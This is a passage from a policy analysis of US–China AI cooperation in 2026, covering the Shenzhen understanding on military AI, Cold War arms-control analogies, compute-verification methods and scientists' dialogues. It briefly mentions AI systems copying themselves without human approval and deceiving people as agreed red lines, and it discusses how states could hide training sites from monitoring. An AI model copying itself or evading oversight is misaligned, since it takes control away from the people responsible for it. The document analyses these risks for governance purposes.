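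The Chinese account of the 19 November meeting includes a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for China and the US to work together against safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

Trump's statements that week are hard to reconcile. In his speech in Shenzhen he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good", though he added that "we have to be careful". He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Perhaps he objects to international bodies but not to an arrangement between two presidents. But when reporters asked what minimal safeguards would involve, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald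 Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

### Who controls military AI?

Bessent made the most striking claim from Shenzhen when he told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on military AI. He said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and added in the same sentence that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

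A ship's defences may have to shoot down an incoming missile faster than a sailor can react. A system that did this by itself would break a rule requiring human control over every military decision, but a rule covering only major actions might allow it. For attacks, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the similar question of whether a commander can approve a whole operation or somebody must confirm each strike.

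In the more cautious Chinese account, Xi called for human control of AI, but there is no mention of any limit on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. Bessent may have accurately described what the leaders said in private, or he may have given a general remark about human control a more precise meaning than Xi intended. We cannot tell which from the public accounts. China has not been reported as denying what he said, but that does not commit it to anything.

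TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Both armed forces also have reasons to interpret the understanding loosely. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says China's army wants AI to decide faster than its opponents. He worries that commanders under wartime pressure would come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also thinks both sides still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war.

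The Shenzhen understanding covers many more decisions than the Lima agreement but is much less definite. Its immediate value may be that an American or Chinese official can now cite it when arguing against a fully autonomous weapon. Its usefulness in Beijing depends on whether Xi has told his officials about it.

### Agreement in spite of race talk

On the day Bessent described the military understanding, Trump said at a White House press conference that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and also that "whoever wins SI wins". CNBC asked Bessent to explain this combination, according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report (Frudd, 2026). Bessent answered that the issue had two very different parts. The United States was ahead in the race and had to stay ahead, he said, but keeping a human involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

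Race framing does not make every agreement impossible. Trump's officials used it before, during and after the negotiations and still set up a dialogue, even though China had more reason to resent their actions than their words. The previous administration's record also fits poorly with the view that words matter most. Biden gave safety more weight in public and Trump talked about winning far more often, yet Trump's officials created a continuing dialogue and agreed to open a channel. Biden's officials held one unproductive meeting in Geneva, though he also got the nuclear agreement.

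The dialogue is a weak test of whether race framing undermines cooperation, because neither government gave up any chips, models or weapons in return for it. A critic of race framing can accept that rivals will make promises that require no sacrifice. The critic expects them not to make promises that do, and so far they have not. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship could support. He said this was because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. His explanation is about the competition itself, and it could be true even if nobody called it a race.

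Trump's remark on 29 September is better evidence that race thinking limits cooperation, because he cited the need to beat Chinese companies as his reason for refusing shared rules. But he might have refused for the same reason if he had spoken of "commercial competition". Talk of a race is compatible with narrow agreements, but we don't yet know whether it prevents broader ones.

### Why did they agree in 2026?

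American officials were already talking about a race in October 2025, when Xi suggested cooperating on AI and got no clear answer. They were still talking about a race in September 2026, when the two governments set up the dialogue. Since the language hardly changed, something else must explain why the two governments agreed to a dialogue in 2026 but not in 2025.

The AI incidents of 2026 cannot have been the reason the talks began, because Bessent announced the talks in May, before the attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach. But the incidents may have given the negotiators something specific to agree on. The Hugging Face attack took place only two months before the September summit, and the two governments then agreed on a channel for exactly this sort of event.

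Fear of terrorists and criminals could have played a part from the start, but it was probably not the main reason. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos could find thousands of software flaws, and Bessent has repeatedly mentioned non-state actors. But a line for reporting accidents does little to stop terrorists, because they will not tell either government their plans. If this fear had been the main reason, we would expect more about safeguards on open-weight models or controls on dangerous biological materials. Bessent also uses the danger of attacks to argue for racing. He told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

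Trade bargaining explains the form of the dialogue fairly well. Trade negotiators set it up during trade consultations and now lead it, and China's commerce ministry listed it among the results of those talks. The September summit also extended the trade truce to 10 January 2027 and advanced a plan to give better tariff treatment to $30 billion of goods in each direction. An AI dialogue was an easy way for both leaders to show that the visit had achieved something. But there is no public evidence that either side made a trade concession to get the other's agreement on AI. China also kept talking about AI after the November chip rule, which it might not have done if it had seen the dialogue mainly as a way to get chips.

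The leaders' friendship may explain why that rule did not wreck the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times reported that Trump told Xi there would never be trouble while the two of them were in charge. Their friendship probably also made it easier to reach an unwritten understanding. But agreement did not depend on friendship, since Biden and Xi had no such friendship and still agreed on nuclear weapons.

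These causes probably worked together. The trade talks brought the right officials together, the incidents gave them a practical problem to solve, and the leaders protected the result from the dispute over chips. How much each contributed should become clearer in early 2027, because the trade truce is due to expire on 10 January and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to push for stricter chip controls. If the truce collapses and officials still meet to discuss AI, the dialogue did not depend on trade. If they stop meeting even though AI agents keep breaking into other people's computers, shared danger was a weaker motive than both governments have claimed.

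## Which kinds of cooperation can rivals manage?

The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed mainly on things that required neither to give up much. During the Cold War, the American and Soviet governments made more demanding agreements while pointing thousands of nuclear weapons at each other. They kept some of those agreements for decades, but the Soviet Union secretly broke one almost from the start.

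### What the Cold War rivals agreed

| Agreement | What both sides wanted | How they could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | To avoid a war caused by slow messages | Operators sent test messages every hour | Leaders used it in the 1967 Arab–Israeli war and later crises |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | To keep nuclear weapons out of orbit | Radar and satellites, but no inspections in orbit | As far as anyone knows, no country has stationed a nuclear weapon there |
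| Smallpox campaign, 1967–1980 | To end a disease that kept crossing borders | Health workers hunted for cases, and outside commissions confirmed the results | The last natural case occurred in 1977 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | To stop other countries getting the bomb | Inspectors account for nuclear material in states without the bomb | Nine states have the bomb today, though President Kennedy had feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s |
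| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | To give up weapons that poorer states could copy | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly built a huge programme |

The hotline was the easiest of these because neither side had to disclose anything about its weapons or trust the other's messages. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. Eight months later the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link.

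The campaign to eradicate smallpox gave neither the United States nor the Soviet Union a military advantage, since vaccinating a village in India protected Americans and Russians equally. A Soviet health official proposed the campaign in 1958, the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American doctor led the work from 1967. Yet according to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, the Soviet Union was producing smallpox as a weapon while it helped to eradicate the disease.

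Through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the superpowers mostly restricted other countries and went on building warheads themselves. Inspectors visited countries that had promised not to have nuclear weapons, and even there they could miss a lot. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors who regularly visited its declared sites, and they learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

The Biological Weapons Convention required the superpowers themselves to give up biological weapons, but it had no inspections. The United States had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans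 were cheating too, and without inspections the Americans had no good way to convince them otherwise.

### What the rivals were saying at the time

Kennedy privately told the head of NASA in 1962 that going to the Moon was a race whether they liked it or not. In September 1963 he proposed at the United Nations that Americans and Russians go there together. The two countries didn't do so, but they signed the Outer Space Treaty while both were still trying to get there first. Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, criticises race language about AI but accepts that the space race helped bring about the treaty.

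Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed a treaty with it in 1987 that abolished a class of missiles. The main change in between was that Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power and accepted inspectors on Soviet soil. When the Biological Weapons Convention was signed in 1972, relations were unusually warm and both governments talked about peaceful coexistence, yet the Soviet Union secretly kept developing biological weapons.

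One episode suggests that language can help rivals cooperate. In June 1963 Kennedy gave a speech at American University that asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union. Khrushchev praised it, and within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground. But Kennedy also announced in the speech that the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere as long as others did, so his language alone may not explain Khrushchev's response.

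### Where the comparison with AI fails

Kennedy and Khrushchev could agree to stop a test and order their own armed forces to comply, because their governments owned the missiles. Private companies own most of the leading AI models. A president who agreed to limit AI would need legal powers over these companies, which have customers worldwide and may know much more about the technology than his officials do.

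AI models are also easy to copy. A country can watch its rival cut up a missile and know that there is one fewer, but if the rival deletes a model, another copy may exist elsewhere. An agreement to delete dangerous models would therefore be nearly worthless unless the countries already trusted each other, and a limit would have to apply before anyone had trained the model.

A country's strength in AI is also harder to judge by counting. Satellites could count missile silos, and rivals could learn a lot about a country's strength from the total. They can learn almost nothing from a count of AI models, and better algorithms can make the same computers far more useful without any visible change. Scott adds that the space race had clear milestones, such as reaching orbit, while AI improves continuously.

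Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to uranium, because they are scarce and, unlike software, can't be copied. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) therefore looks to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs nuclear inspections, for methods that might carry over. However, an inspector can measure whether a uranium sample is suitable for a bomb, while a chip looks the same whether it is running a hospital's software or training a forbidden model.

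### What would each kind of cooperation give away?

The early locks on nuclear weapons, called permissive action links, were simple enough that the United States could tell the Soviet Union about them without revealing how its weapons worked. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines where AI offers similar opportunities. It considers whether cooperation would make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software.

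Applied to the kinds of cooperation that governments and researchers have proposed, these questions suggest roughly this order, starting with the least revealing:

| Cooperation | What a rival could learn or gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | That a system failed, and perhaps what it can do | Governments dislike admitting failures |
| Shared definitions and testing procedures | Little, if both sides know the material already | Each side may push standards that suit its own companies |
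| Keeping dangerous capabilities from criminals and terrorists | Little about the best models, but perhaps something about weapons | Both must restrict their own companies |
| Joint safety research | Methods that may also make models more useful | Safety and performance are hard to separate |
| Limits on development | Where the computers are and what they do | Each must be able to catch the other cheating |

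The risk of cooperating depends as much on the specific task as on the type of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can write shared procedures fairly safely, because they would mostly be putting existing knowledge into an agreed form. For instance, they could agree on what counts as an AI incident and who should hear about it. Developing tests for AI models together is riskier, because testers look for ways to get the best possible performance out of a model, and some of those methods turn out to be valuable. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and companies now build the same instruction into some products. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may also contain information about making one.

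Scott Bessent's plan to exchange practices for testing models before release would be fairly safe if officials compared when to test and who sees the results, but much more sensitive if they exchanged the test questions.

Joint safety research has a similar problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind that people prefer. This made models both better behaved and more attractive as products, so sharing such a method may help a rival company as much as it helps the public. A technique that only stopped a system from copying itself without permission would be closer to the nuclear locks, and a leading country would have good reason to give it away.

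Bucknall and colleagues also consider it relatively safe for rivals to cooperate on verification research, which develops ways to check claims about AI. Verification mostly confirms what a system's owner already knows, so the research shouldn't make the system more capable. A rival might still hide a flaw in a jointly designed tool and later use it to fake compliance. Publishing the code and paying people to find flaws would reduce that danger.

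Their assessment covers the risks of cooperation but not how much good each kind would do. The safest projects may be safe partly because they change so little. For example, two governments could spend years agreeing on definitions while the danger grew.

Keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists may offer the best balance. As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and China would mainly be restricting others. They have already agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency. They could also develop common standards for protecting model weights from theft without revealing their own defences, much as countries have done for encryption. The hard part would be agreeing on when an open-weight model is too dangerous to publish.

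### How would anyone check a limit on AI?

If the United States and China agreed to cap the computation used to train any model, inspectors would need to know what the declared data centres were doing and whether there were any undeclared ones, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

The owner of a declared data centre would report what the centre was computing, and inspectors would check that the report was true and accounted for all the computing power. They might use records kept by the chips themselves, devices that intercept data passing between chips, or sensors that measure electricity. They could also interview staff, encourage whistleblowers and use spies. Baker and colleagues think each of these six methods could eventually provide separate evidence of compliance. But developers have yet to build or seriously test much of the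 equipment, and a determined state could probably evade it today. Whistleblower programmes could start sooner, though their success depends on how many people know about the cheating and dare to report it.

Researchers have made some progress on the equipment. In a laboratory, Kimpson (2026) detected hidden training by measuring the current that a single chip drew (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*). *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to record traffic between a data centre and the outside world, but the device is still a schematic design.

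Neither country will want inspectors to see its models or data. Harack (2026) describes a way round this in *AI Verification*. Both sides inspect a piece of code, one side runs it on its private data, and the other sees only the result. The British government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated the idea. It relies on *confidential computing*, a security feature of recent Nvidia chips that shields data while the chip is using it. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it to keep out an American or Chinese government that tried hard to break in. For state secrets, he suggests checking the computations in a neutral data centre that both sides guard. That would take several more years of research and agreement on where to put the centre.

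Finding undeclared data centres may be harder still. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably spot a site with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which draws around 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. At a site with 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. The 10,000-chip figure is based on one analysis, in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, though the sample included only four smaller ones.

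How much this matters depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would ban training runs above totals ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a secret site would reach those totals after:

| Size of site | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
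| 100 chips | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

A site at the edge of what satellites can detect would break the strictest limit on computation in three days but would need eight years to break the loosest. Governments could therefore verify a high limit much more easily than a low one. But better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability, so governments would have to lower a limit that was safe at first, and verifying it would get harder each year.

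A country that wanted to cheat could also hide a bigger site or divide the work between several small ones. Researchers have traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each. Most of those chips are presumably used for harmless purposes, but an inspector couldn't be sure.

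New chips are easier to track than old ones, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced processors and one Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could in principle track each chip from the factory. But China would also have to let them into its own chip factories, which it is building so that foreigners cannot control its supply.

Scher and Thiergart (2025) are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They think governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice if they wanted to badly enough, although most of the methods need years of research. Nobody can yet verify that a rival has no secret project in small buildings, or that it hasn't found an algorithm that makes the agreed limit meaningless. This gap is serious because restraint breaks down in the formal models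 of pacing when rivals can hide their progress for too long.

The Cold War suggests that rivals can start by testing verification methods together. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. The two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests in 1974, but it did not come into force until 1990, after they had agreed on how to check it. The United States and China could try out monitoring equipment on one unimportant data centre each, long before they agreed to limit anything.

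### Scientists kept talking

Official cooperation on AI safety nearly stopped when Trump returned to office in 2025, but unofficial contacts continued. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by the recent graduate Yaqi Li, describes several of them. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019. They have also published a glossary, last updated in January 2026, that explains how Americans and Chinese define the same terms.

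The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from both countries. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines" for AI, which included copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. They met again in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss AI that deceives people. In Singapore that year, 88 people from 11 countries signed a joint list of priorities for safety research. In March 2026, the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare rules for frontier AI.

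Li argues that these contacts survived because private foundations and universities pay for them. American and Chinese cooperation on climate relied on senior politicians, and it shrank when they lost interest. The explanation is reasonable, but Li's stronger claim that joint research intensified during the freeze rests on a list of events. Counting meetings and joint papers before and after January 2025 would be a better test. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, but their complete figures end in 2022, and most American safety papers have no foreign author.

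China also created a body for such contacts, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which was launched in Paris in February 2025. The coalition includes Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research centres under the industry ministry. Its best-known figures include Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao. Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has warned that AI could eliminate humanity.

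The association may be less substantial than its name suggests. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found no sign that it had its own staff or budget, whereas Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and soon had more than 100 employees. The association represents China abroad, and its website was only in English. It does not test models itself, although some of its members do. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

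Singer and colleagues think the government supports the association mostly because it wants to take part in international discussions. They also see signs of real concern. A Politburo study session in April 2025 called for systems to monitor AI, warn of dangers and respond to emergencies. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have also signed voluntary safety commitments.

More recent statements go further. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* quotes Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control" and a September framework from China's main standards body for AI security, which warns that AI may improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. MIRI, an American research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, chose statements that support its hopes. They are good evidence that fear of losing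 control now appears in official documents, but a rule that made a Chinese company delay a dangerous model would be much better evidence that the government will act on that fear.

### Does anyone in power listen?

According to China Focus, the researchers in Washington who meet Chinese scientists and the experts who brief Congress on competing with China mostly belong to different circles. For example, there is no official process for bringing the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary into American technical standards. The glossary could have been useful in September 2026, when the American and Chinese governments used different names for the subject of their dialogue.

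Chinese participants are often closer to their government, so their advice may be more likely to reach officials. But their American colleagues can't always tell whether they are hearing a scientist's opinion or an official message. There is no public evidence that the scientists' meetings led to the official dialogue, which came out of trade talks.

Unofficial contacts have sometimes helped governments cooperate later. In 1986 a private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. This showed that the Soviet authorities would accept American monitors there, two years before the official experiment. It was possible only because Gorbachev allowed it, so such contacts may matter most when a leader is already looking for a way to cooperate.

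### Could talks be a way to stall or spy?

Both sides will certainly try to learn from each other. Li recommends the Brookings–Tsinghua talks to American officials as a source of intelligence on Chinese thinking, and Chinese officials presumably value them for the same reason. This is mostly harmless when people discuss definitions and published research, but more dangerous when visitors check the chips in a data centre, because they could also learn about its security.

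Arms control negotiators have already found ways to allow inspections while limiting what inspectors can learn. Under the Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, countries let others fly over their territory and take photographs, but only with approved cameras of a fixed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft first or insist on providing its own. An AI agreement could similarly limit inspectors' instruments so that inspectors could detect a forbidden training run but not copy the model.

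Delay is a danger mainly when one side pauses its work during talks, because the other could use the time to catch up. The present dialogue doesn't require either country to pause, so neither can use it to gain time that way. Either government could still use the dialogue to put off domestic rules, by arguing that they should wait for an international agreement. If the two governments negotiated a limit, they could protect themselves by starting any pause on the same day, and only after each had inspectors in place.
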